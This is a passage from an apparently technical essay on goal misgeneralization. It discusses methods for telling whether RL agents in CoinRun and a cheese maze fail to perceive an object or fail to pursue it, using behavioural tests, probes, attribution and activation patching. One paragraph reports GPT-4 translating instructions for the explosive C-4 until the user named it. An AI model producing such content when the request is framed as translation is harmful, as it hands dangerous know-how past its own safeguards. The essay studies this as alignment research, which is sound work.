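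The same paper shows an observer falling back on its prior. The researchers trained a second network, ToMnet, to watch other agents and predict their behaviour. Some of those agents could see part of the maze, while others were blind and received only their own last action and reward. ToMnet could distinguish blind agents from sighted ones by their past behaviour. It also estimated which object each sighted agent preferred, but its estimate for blind agents stayed at the prior because their movements carried no information about their preferences. An agent that misses only coins is harder for an observer to interpret, because nothing about its movement suggests blindness.

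A language model provides a more recent example of how much the second unknown can matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids written as text. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads facts from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. The whole grid was in the model's input, so having the information did not guarantee an accurate internal map.

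That figure is probably somewhat too high. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by chance. And when Arghal and colleagues altered the activity at single layers, the model's moves did not change, which leaves some doubt about whether the model uses the map recovered by the probe to choose its moves. Still, an observer who judged this model by its moves alone would have mistaken many errors of representation for a lack of purpose.

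### How far behaviour can settle the matter

Watching the agent more closely in training would not have helped either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an observer can infer about an agent that chooses the best action according to an internal model of the world. In the paper's example, an AI system picks one of two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. Two different internal models agree exactly on everything observed in training. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure. The treatments now have expected scores of 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The second treatment is best under the first model and the first treatment is best under the other, so the observer can't tell which one the system will choose.

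Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision after such a change only if the training data satisfy a certain inequality. Roughly, the inequality is easier to satisfy when the new situation was common in training. As the training probability of the new situation approaches zero, the inequality cannot hold, and the observer cannot rule out any decision. In CoinRun, the training probability of a coin halfway along the level was zero. The theorem concerns idealized agents, but it is consistent with what happened in CoinRun, where observers could not tell from the training runs what the agent would do when the coin was moved.

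A broader result covers behaviour in every situation, including test levels. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all of the agent's abilities and defects, and they mention that defects can come from false beliefs. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is enough to prove this.

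Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. A planner that ignores its reward and always follows the policy, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, takes hardly more information to describe than the policy itself. The same is true of a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward for doing exactly what the policy does. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward gives another simple explanation. A planner that always picks the worst action and is penalized for reaching the end of a CoinRun level produces the same run as a competent planner rewarded for reaching it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rationality that no amount of observation can supply. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

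In the theorem's terms, the onlooker in CoinRun has put all the prior probability on planners that perceive the whole scene. But the dispute over the coin is much narrower than the one in the theorem. Both explanations of the run are sensible, and they differ on the factual question of whether the network's activity changes when a coin is present. They can also predict different behaviour in experiments designed to distinguish them.

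The theorem has nevertheless led to doubts about the distinction between the two kinds of failure. Some AI safety researchers treat robustness as two-dimensional, asking separately whether a system's capabilities survive a shift and whether its goal does. One might argue that if nobody can separate a policy into abilities and goals, there is no point in having the second dimension.

The reply is that the theorem rules out only separating an agent's goal from its planning ability using behaviour alone, and in practice people have other information. Some robots plan their movements by searching for a path that scores well on a reward function written by their designers. On a hard task, the search can get stuck and the robot then does badly. Anyone who reads the reward function can tell that the planner is at fault. An observer who assumed a perfect planner would make the same mistake as one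 who assumed perfect perception in CoinRun, and would infer a different reward function from the one the designers wrote. For systems whose goals nobody wrote down, researchers can experiment, for example by training the system a little further or, with language models, by changing the prompt.

This reply is convincing about the coin, but it depends on information that the skilled run itself does not provide. The distinction is also worth making because capability failures may fade as systems improve, while a wrong goal may become more dangerous.

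### What it means to be capable of the intended goal

Further training also plays a central part in the definition of Shah and his co-authors. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it can quickly learn to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any further training, it already performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things are true in the test setting:

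- The model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition requires the model to have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, though not to represent a goal internally. Skilled movement alone is not enough. In CoinRun, the agent must also be able to detect a coin in an unusual place and get to it. Jumping up to a high ledge may take a manoeuvre that the agent seldom needed when every coin was at the end of the level.

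An appendix illustrates the requirement with a flight-booking program that weighs each flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it involves flying at night. The program is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because changing one weight would make it do so, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. By analogy, a CoinRun agent is capable of collecting moved coins if its coin feature works everywhere, even if that feature has little influence on its actions. An agent with no usable feature for those coins is not capable of collecting them unless it can acquire one quickly. How quickly it would have to do so remains open, and the paper calls its definition of capability provisional.

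The idea of capability came from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming model Codex. When a prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could. To distinguish misalignment from incapacity, the paper counted this behavior as misalignment only if the model was capable of both writing the better code and telling situations that called for good code from those that called for buggy code.

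That second condition is the most relevant here, though *Goal Misgeneralization* does not state it separately. In CoinRun, it would require the agent to be able to distinguish a level with a coin on the ledge from the same level without one. The Codex researchers also considered whether unfamiliar prompts had simply confused the model. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, since the training data contained plenty of poor code. That argument does not apply to a coin in the middle of a level, because the original CoinRun agent never encountered one in training.

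### What skilled navigation does establish

If an agent's actions change reliably when a saw moves, its network registers the saw, because a difference in the image can affect the actions of a network without memory only by changing the network's internal activity. But that activity can also change without affecting the actions, so a network may register the saw even if the agent's actions stay the same.

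Even the positive conclusion depends on the hazards varying. In the platform game of Cherepanov and colleagues, a fixed routine often succeeded. CoinRun is a better test because its chasms, saws and enemies change from level to level, so a fixed routine would eventually run into one.

An agent that has the coin as its goal, registers it where it lies, and can steer to it will usually collect it. An agent that skillfully runs past a reachable coin therefore probably fails to meet at least one of these conditions. The run is good evidence that the agent can steer to the coin, unless reaching it takes an unusual jump. The remaining possibilities are that the agent has a different goal, that it fails to register the coin where it lies, or both.

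## Behavioural tests that separate not seeing from not wanting

To test whether an agent registers an object it passes, an experimenter can change the object and see whether the agent's actions change too. Biologists used this method on African mole-rats, burrowing rodents long considered blind because they show no obvious reaction to light. In *Light Perception in Two Strictly Subterranean Rodents*, Kott, Šumbera and Němec (2010) let mole-rats of two species nest in either a lit box or a dark one. Both species chose the dark box significantly more often, so they can see light.

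In the same test with one blue box and one green box, the mole-rats chose at random. They may be unable to distinguish the colours, or they may distinguish them and have no preference. Kott and colleagues called the result inconclusive and recommended conditioning experiments, which train an animal to respond to one colour.

Tests on artificial agents have the same asymmetry. If an agent reaches an object more often than it would by chance, its network registers the object, because the object's presence has affected its actions. If the agent passes the object by, the network may still register it, since an agent that sees the object but doesn't want it would do the same. The table gives the predictions for six tests.

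| Test | Registers the object and pursues it | Registers it but is indifferent | Does not register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object drawn or left invisible | Reaches it more often when drawn | No difference | No difference |
| Changed object alone, proxy removed | Goes to it | Wanders or follows a habit | Wanders or follows a habit |
| Changed object beside a familiar one | Sometimes chooses it | Chooses the familiar one | Chooses the familiar one |
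| Object reachable only by a detour | Takes the detour, less often as the cost rises | Does not take it | Does not take it |
| Object directly in the agent's path | Touches it | Touches it | Touches it |
| Brief retraining with reward for the object | Needs little or none | Learns quickly | Learns slowly |

The last two columns differ only for retraining. The other five tests can show that an agent registers an object, but a negative result can't rule that out.

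### Counting accidental contacts

An agent running through a level touches some objects by accident. An experimenter can measure how often this happens by leaving the object in the game without drawing it and running the same agent on the same levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line in their simplified maze stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

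Let $b$ be this baseline and $p$ the rate at which the agent reaches the visible object. If the agent either steers to the object or acts as if it were absent, the share $s$ of episodes in which it steers is

$$s=\frac{p-b}{1-b}.$$

An agent that reaches the object in 36% of episodes, with a baseline of 20%, steers to it in only 20% of them.

A different agent makes a poor baseline because its skills may differ too. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a simple policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The trained agent reached the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and the simple policy in 55.5%. But the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and at not getting stuck, which could explain the whole gap. Comparing the trained agent's results with a visible and an invisible coin avoids this problem, because the agent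 has the same skills in both conditions.

A rate below the baseline is also evidence that the agent detects the object, as when mole-rats avoid a lit box. Similarly, an agent might treat a recoloured coin as a hazard and jump over it.

Counting how often the agent touches the coin can miss weak effects. If drawing the coin raises the probability of a jump from 12% to 20%, the agent will still usually run past. Comparing action probabilities on single frames with and without the coin can reveal such an effect. Almost any change to the pixels will shift those probabilities slightly, so the coin's effect should be compared with the effect of changing an equally large patch of background.

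### Removing the proxy

In CoinRun, an agent that pursues the right-hand end of the level might ignore a coin that it would collect if it were not heading there. An experimenter can remove this competition between goals by starting the agent at the end of the level with a coin behind it. A maze in which the goal object had no fixed position during training has no such location proxy.

An agent that wanders can reach the goal object by chance. In the simplified maze, a randomly moving agent usually reached it before time ran out, though it needed 96 steps on average and a trained agent needed 4. The number of steps is therefore a better measure than the share of episodes in which the agent arrives.

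Removing the proxy can also put the agent in a situation it never met in training. Armstrong and colleagues show a CoinRun agent jumping against the right-hand wall while a coin is in view behind the character, and conclude that the agent pursues the right-hand end of the level. But in training the coin was always ahead of the character, so the network may never have learned to respond to a coin behind it.

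### Choosing between two objects

Researchers have studied forced choices most thoroughly in image classifiers. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed networks images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, and the networks more often named the texture's category. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a network may still encode the shape in its intermediate layers when texture determines the answer. Similarly, an agent that always chooses a yellow gem over a red line may register both.

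The usual score can also hide a failure to recognize either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula for shape bias as $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. On the benchmark's 1,280 images, a network with 800 shape answers and 400 texture answers scores 0.67. A network with 8 and 4 gets the same score, although its answers match a cue on only 12 images. A test of an agent should therefore report how often it reaches neither object.

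Another problem arises when one cue is easier to detect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture in these images covered a wide area, which gave it a stronger signal than the shape. The original colour-against-shape maze had a similar imbalance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image, which hid about half of the lines, hid only about 20% of the gems. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object is visible, and reaches either first with equal probability when both or neither are visible. It will reach the gem first in

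$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.8-0.5)=65\%$$

of episodes. An observer could easily mistake that for a mild preference for yellow.

Even a real preference doesn't reveal which feature the agent uses. *Why do seals have cones?* describes a harbour seal that earned a reward for choosing blue over green. The seal chose blue more often than chance, but the paper attributes this to brightness rather than colour vision, because the seal chose at random when blue and green looked about equally bright to it. Experiments on agents should likewise vary brightness, size and contrast separately from colour.

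### Detours and objects in the way

A detour test puts the object off the agent's route, so the agent must take extra steps to reach it. The agent will then rarely reach it by accident, which makes a positive result easier to interpret. The experimenter can also vary the length of the detour. If the agent takes short detours but not long ones, it registers the object and gives it some weight against its other goals.

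In CoinRun, a 20-step detour lowers the value of a later reward by only about 2%, because the training discount is 0.999 per step. An agent that planned well would therefore make the detour even for a coin it valued very little. But touching a coin normally ends the level, so an agent that also pursued the right-hand end would lose its chance to get there. The test needs coins that don't end the level.

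An agent may make fewer detours for a distant coin because the coin is outside the frame, rather than because the agent wants it less. In a maze, the experimenter can avoid this problem by moving the walls to lengthen the route while keeping the object in the same place in the image. The agent must also have any skill the detour requires, such as jumping to a high ledge.

Arghal and colleagues tested their language model for such diversions by placing a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, the model took the route with the key in 67.3% of runs. Because the model might have favoured that route anyway, they also ran the same grid without the key. The model reached its goal in 75.5% of runs without the key and 71.4% with it.

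Placing the object directly in the agent's path removes the need for special skill and makes the object large and central in the image. However, the invisible-object baseline is then close to 100%, because agents touch the object whether or not they can see it. Contact therefore doesn't show that an agent saw or wanted the object, and the experimenter has to look for other changes, such as slowing down, swerving, or behaving differently after contact.

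### Brief retraining

The remaining test briefly trains the agent with a reward for reaching the changed object. If the network already detects the object, training only has to make that detection influence the agent's actions more. Otherwise, the network must first learn to detect it.

The experimenter can make the test more specific by retraining only the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) did this with image classifiers that relied too heavily on backgrounds. The networks had also learned features of the foreground, but their last layer gave the background more weight. Retraining that layer on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the answer matched or beat the leading methods of the time.

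That success may not carry over to CoinRun, where the end of the level predicted the reward perfectly. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), a misleading feature was also perfectly correlated with the right answer. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, but the comparison network reached 88%. The paper suggests that some information about the real feature may have been lost in earlier layers. The network could still separate broad categories, such as vehicles and animals, 97% of the time. An agent might similarly detect an object on a ledge without distinguishing a coin from other objects.

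How quickly a model relearns a behaviour can only be judged against a control. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) made this comparison with language models that had stopped writing stories with a plot twist after further training. These models relearned the twist from far fewer examples than a control model needed, which suggests that they had kept much of the underlying ability.

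Slow learning is harder to interpret. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network to stop using some of the rules it had learned, then measured how long the network took to relearn them. After a short suppression, the network relearned most of the rules much faster than a new network learned them. But the lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. A CoinRun agent with a strong habit of running right might also learn slowly even though it registers the coin.

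How fast an agent learns to pursue coins also depends on how often it touches them. An agent that runs past coins seldom gets the reward it could learn from. Two agents that detect the coin equally well may learn at different speeds because one touches it more often. A fair comparison requires that both have the same number of rewarded contacts.

### Crossing appearance with position

A two-by-two experiment presents the object with either its appearance from training or a changed one, and in either its position from training or a changed one. The invented figures below show how often an agent would reach the object under four explanations, assuming it reaches its target 90% of the time and touches other objects by accident 20% of the time.

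| Explanation | Trained appearance, trained position | Changed appearance, trained position | Trained appearance, changed position | Changed appearance, changed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the trained position | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Misses the new appearance, then wanders | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Misses the new appearance, then heads for the trained position | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
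| Pursues the object but detects it only at trained positions | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The third column distinguishes an agent that pursues a location from one that has trouble recognizing coins only when their colour is new. If a familiar coin is in a new place, the first agent misses it and the other still collects it. The second column is less useful, because an agent that doesn't recognize a recoloured coin may still reach it by running to the usual place.

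The first and last rows are identical, so the design cannot distinguish a location proxy from a detector that works only at trained positions. Such a detector is plausible because the dense layer has separate weights for each position. Adding more episodes or colours would not distinguish the two.

Running the maze without the object can sometimes help distinguish a location proxy from a detector that works only at the trained position. If the agent no longer heads for that position, a location proxy is unlikely and the limited detector is the better explanation. If it still heads there, both explanations remain possible, because an agent that detects no object may go to the usual place out of habit.

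Experimenters should run all four combinations rather than estimate the fourth from the other three, because Srivastava and colleagues found that the losses from separate changes do not simply add up. Moving the coin in CoinRun also leaves it without a wall beside it, so a fuller design would vary the wall separately.

### From ten episodes to a conclusion

Suppose an experimenter gives even odds to two hypotheses about a recoloured coin. Under the first, the agent registers the coin and pursues it, and will approach it in 80% of episodes. Under the second, the coin has no effect on the agent, which will come near it by accident in 20% of episodes. The agent approaches the coin in seven episodes out of ten. The likelihood ratio is

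$$\frac{0.8^7\times 0.2^3}{0.2^7\times 0.8^3}=\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{7-3}=4^4=256.$$

The odds move from 1:1 to 256:1, which makes the first hypothesis 99.6% probable.

This confidence depends on the assumed rates, especially the accidental rate. In the table, the rates vary while the seven approaches and the even priors stay the same.

| Rate if the agent pursues the coin | Accidental rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it pursues the coin |
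|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 256 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 149 | 99.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 48% |

Underestimating how often the agent reaches the coin by accident is a far more serious error here than overestimating how reliably it pursues the coin, which makes little difference. If the accidental rate is really 60%, the ten episodes are slight evidence against pursuit. Armstrong and colleagues' simple policy reached more than half of the moved coins in CoinRun, so an experimenter who guessed 20% there could be badly misled. The invisible-object test measures the rate, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess it.

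If the agent had approached in only three episodes, the ratio would have been 256 to 1 against pursuit. But the second hypothesis covers both an agent that doesn't register the coin and an agent that is indifferent to it. If each had started at a probability of 25%, each would have ended at 49.8%, so the experiment would not have helped distinguish between them.

Ten episodes with one agent are evidence about that agent only. Changing the random seed changes the agent's starting weights and its training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference, and that some unusual agents appeared about once in 500 training runs. If five seeds all give the same result, up to 45% of seeds could still behave differently, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 matching seeds, the limit falls to 14%. An experimenter would need about 1,500 seeds to have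 a 95% chance of seeing a type of agent that occurs once in 500 runs.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another kind of test is to see what an agent does once it no longer has to act to get an outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this idea to define intention. In the first version of its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. If the money were guaranteed, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

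To apply the idea without knowing an agent's beliefs or goals, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version. Let $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ be the policy that the agent follows in environment $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mathcal{M}'$ be the same environment with the outcome fixed at the value it had under that policy. The outcome counts as intended if

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M})\neq\Gamma(\mathcal{M}').$$

The full definition allows an agent to intend several outcomes together, in particular circumstances. It excludes side effects by requiring the smallest set of fixed outcomes that changes the policy.

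Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun by supposing that a coin is placed directly in front of the agent. They report that the standard agent still goes on to the end of the level, and conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places no longer goes on to the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They acknowledge that they cannot check every set of outcomes. Strictly, the result shows only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the standard agent's behaviour.

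This test has a practical difficulty. If the level ends when the agent touches the coin, as it did in training, there is no later behaviour to observe. If the level continues after the coin disappears, an agent without memory cannot tell from the next frame that it has already collected one.

The deeper problem is that the experimenter guarantees the coin in the game, but the agent can respond only if its network registers the change. If an agent pursues coins but doesn't register the one in front of it, it behaves the same way with or without the guarantee, so $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})=\Gamma(\mathcal{M}')$, and the test classifies the coin as unintended. An agent that registers the coin but is indifferent to it gets the same classification.

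Ward and colleagues state the assumption behind this problem, that the observer and the agent share a causal model of the environment. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it chooses the best policy after every possible intervention. A coin-seeking agent that misses moved coins is not robustly optimal, so the proof does not cover it.

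Their tests on the language model GPT-4 produced a similar ambiguity. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since its behaviour changed once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm. The first is about what the model recognized and the second is about its goals, and the changed answer fits both.

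### Measuring goal-directedness while allowing for perception

Recent work has tried to separate an agent's pursuit of a goal from its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a given goal:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{best score possible with its abilities}-\text{random score}}.$$

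A value of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had random error. The researchers first tested each model on estimating a block's height alone. They then compared its towers with those of a simulated builder that made the same estimation errors but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when only estimating a height, so limited ability to estimate heights did not fully explain the poor results.

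The same correction could change the verdict on a CoinRun agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent reaches moved coins 35% of the time and would reach 20% by accident. If it registers every coin and could reach 90% of them, its goal-directedness towards coins is $0.15/0.70$, or 0.21. If it registers only a quarter of the coins, the best it could do is

$$0.25\times 90\%+0.75\times 20\%=37.5\%,$$

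and its goal-directedness is $0.15/0.175$, or 0.86. The same behaviour counts as weak pursuit of coins in the first case and strong pursuit in the second.

To use this correction, the experimenter has to measure perception separately. Everitt and colleagues could ask a language model for a block's height, but a CoinRun agent can't say where the coin is. Their method also assumes that a model puts more effort into a short subtask than into a longer task, and it only measures pursuit of the goal given in the prompt.

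When a system has its own perception model, researchers can directly compare how well it detects objects with how often the system succeeds. *StopWatch* finds that its navigation system succeeds more often with the kinds of object that its perception model detects more reliably when they are in view. This supports the idea that differences in perception explain the differences in success, although small or partly hidden objects may be both harder to detect and harder to reach.

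*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, because both behavioural and internal accounts depend on disputed assumptions about what a goal is. If that is right, a score such as 0.86 depends partly on the observer's choices. An experimenter can still test, without first defining a goal, whether an agent acts differently with a visible coin than with an invisible one in the same place.

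## Looking inside the network for the object

If an agent moves past a visible object in every behavioural test, it may not register the object, or it may register it without using that information. A researcher with access to the network can distinguish these cases by testing whether the network's internal activity varies with the object and whether that activity affects what the agent does.

| Does activity vary with the object? | Does that activity affect the action? | Explanation supported |
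|---|---|---|
| No | It cannot | The agent does not register the object |
| Yes | No | The agent registers the object but does not use the information |
| Yes | Yes, but the agent often passes the object | The object carries some weight, and something else often outweighs it |
| Yes | Yes, and the agent goes to the object | The agent pursues the object |

An agent might register a coin without using the information because it has a different goal, or because its filters respond to a moved coin but its dense layer has no trained weights for that part of the image. Whether the network registers the coin can also vary by layer. A coin changes the image, so it almost always changes the activity of the first few layers. It is more useful to test how far through the network that difference persists.

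### Reading the object with a probe

To look for cheese with a probe, a researcher runs the network on many mazes, records one layer's activity, and trains the probe to predict the cheese's square from that activity. If the probe succeeds on new mazes, the layer's activity contains information about where the cheese is. The test doesn't involve the agent's behavior, so it can't show whether the network uses that information.

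A probe can also find the cheese in a network that makes no use of it. The cheese's pixels pass through the early layers regardless of training, so a probe could probably locate the cheese even in a network with random weights. An untrained network is therefore a useful control. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning on board positions, and found that basic facts about a position were perfectly readable before that training began. Whose turn it was stayed perfectly readable afterwards, but steering the model's activity along the direction that distinguished one player's turn from the other's did not by itself determine the move.

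A powerful probe may also compute some of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Arghal and colleagues tried two kinds of probe on their grid-navigating language model. On 11×11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear probe identified 39.1%. The hidden-layer probe correctly identified between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, so the model evidently represents roughly where the goal is.

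### Attribution maps

An attribution map colours each part of an image by how much it contributes to one of the network's outputs. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. This comes closer than a probe to showing whether the network uses the object, but the effect of a slight change may not predict what would happen if the object disappeared.

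Suppose a coin filter adds up to 3 points to the score for jumping, and its contribution stops growing once the response $r$ reaches 100:

$$\text{contribution}=3\times\frac{\min(r,100)}{100}.$$

If the coin produces a response of 155, changing that response slightly does not affect the score for jumping. The gradient is therefore zero and the map leaves the coin blank, although deleting the coin would lower the score by the full 3 points. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding up gradients along a path from zero activity to the observed activity.

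Even an accurate map is easy to misread. Suppose a CoinRun network's estimate of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate in training, where the coin and the wall appear together. A map of the second network would show the wall lowering the estimate, which a reader could take to mean that the wall is dangerous, although nothing bad ever happens there.

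Researchers also often draw these maps for the critic, which estimates future reward but doesn't choose actions. Langosco and colleagues did this for CoinRun, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Such a map is evidence about what raises the critic's estimate, but only indirect evidence about why the agent keeps running.

### Patching activity from another image

Activation patching tests use directly. The researcher takes two images, $x$ and $x'$, which ideally differ only in the object. Let $h(x)$ be the activity of some chosen channels on image $x$. The researcher runs the network on $x$, replaces $h(x)$ with $h(x')$ partway through, and lets the remaining layers finish. The effect on an action $a$ is

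$$\pi\big(a\mid x,\,h(x')\big)-\pi\big(a\mid x,\,h(x)\big).$$

If the mouse now turns towards the cheese's position in $x'$, those channels carry information about the cheese that later layers use.

In a network without memory or shortcuts around the patched layer, replacing the whole layer would give the same output as showing the agent $x'$. The test becomes informative when the patch covers only part of the layer. It also needs a control, because activations from another input can disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the object. A good control is a patch from a different maze with the cheese in the same place.

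A patch that changes nothing is hard to interpret because other parts of the network may carry the same information. Arghal and colleagues moved either the agent or the goal in 7×7 grids so that the best move changed, and used only cases that the model got right in both versions. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but patching all layers at once did. In 144 control runs where both grids had the same best move, patching never changed the model's move, so the patches were not simply breaking the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that information about the grid is spread across layers. But patching every layer at the positions where the model reads the grid is almost the same as giving it the other grid, so this result does little to show where the information is held.

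A positive result can also mislead. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results depend on the choice of inputs, the size of the patched part and the measure of behaviour. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) adds that editing a single direction of activity can change a model's behaviour without revealing the pathway the model normally uses.

### Making an agent partly blind

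Researchers have deliberately produced a selective perceptual failure in CoinRun. The team that examined an agent frame by frame first found a direction in one layer's activity that responded to buzzsaws. Call this direction $v$. They then changed the weights of the next layer so that it could no longer receive anything along $v$, by multiplying them by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}.$$

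The direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was nearly equivalent to disconnecting it. They made a separate edit for enemies moving left and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
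| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws not drawn | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit multiplied deaths from saws by about 34 and left other failures roughly unchanged. After the other edit, collisions with enemies moving right increased, which is less surprising given that enemies can turn around.

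The last row shows how often the agent would fail if it could not detect saws at all. The edited agent's failure rate rose about 39% of the way from the original rate to that level, so it still detected many saws. Repeating the procedure raised the figure to at most about 50% before other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting saws that the researchers had not found.

This blindness is easy to notice with saws because the character dies when the agent fails to see one. If the coin feature were edited in a similar way in an agent that reliably collects coins, its behavior would be much harder to tell from that of an agent with a wrong goal.

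### When the mouse leaves the cheese

The cheese maze is the most thoroughly examined case of an agent that may see its goal object and not go to it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese away from its usual corner, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region, whose side they varied from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had already become an unreliable guide to the cheese.

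Mini and colleagues took the agent trained with the cheese in a 5×5 region and ran it in 10,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had the cheese outside the training region and contained a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right in 71.4% of the mazes. A logistic regression on three distances was right in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, cutting the errors by a little over a third.

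| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, always guess "cheese" | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to take the cheese as each distance grew. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most in predicting whether it would. In their fuller account of the project, Mini and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse takes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

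The effect of straight-line distance is odd because the mouse has to walk through corridors, so only the number of steps should affect an agent that maximizes discounted reward. Yet when two pieces of cheese are the same number of steps away, the mouse seems more likely to go for the one that is closer in the picture. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two effects, and Mini and colleagues say they are more cautious about it. The two distances from the fork are strongly correlated (0.89), which makes their effects hard to separate. Mini and colleagues also ran the same regression on 13 agents trained with regions of different sizes. The number of steps to the cheese had a negative effect in all 13, but straight-line distance from the fork had a negative effect in only nine, no effect in three, and a slightly positive effect in one.

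Mini and colleagues take the predictability of the mouse's choices as evidence that it pursues different goals in different contexts. But a failure of perception could produce much the same pattern. If the network detected cheese less reliably the farther it was from the training region, the mouse would also leave distant cheese more often. The regression can't separate these explanations because it uses only the maze layout and the mouse's route.

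### Channels that track the cheese

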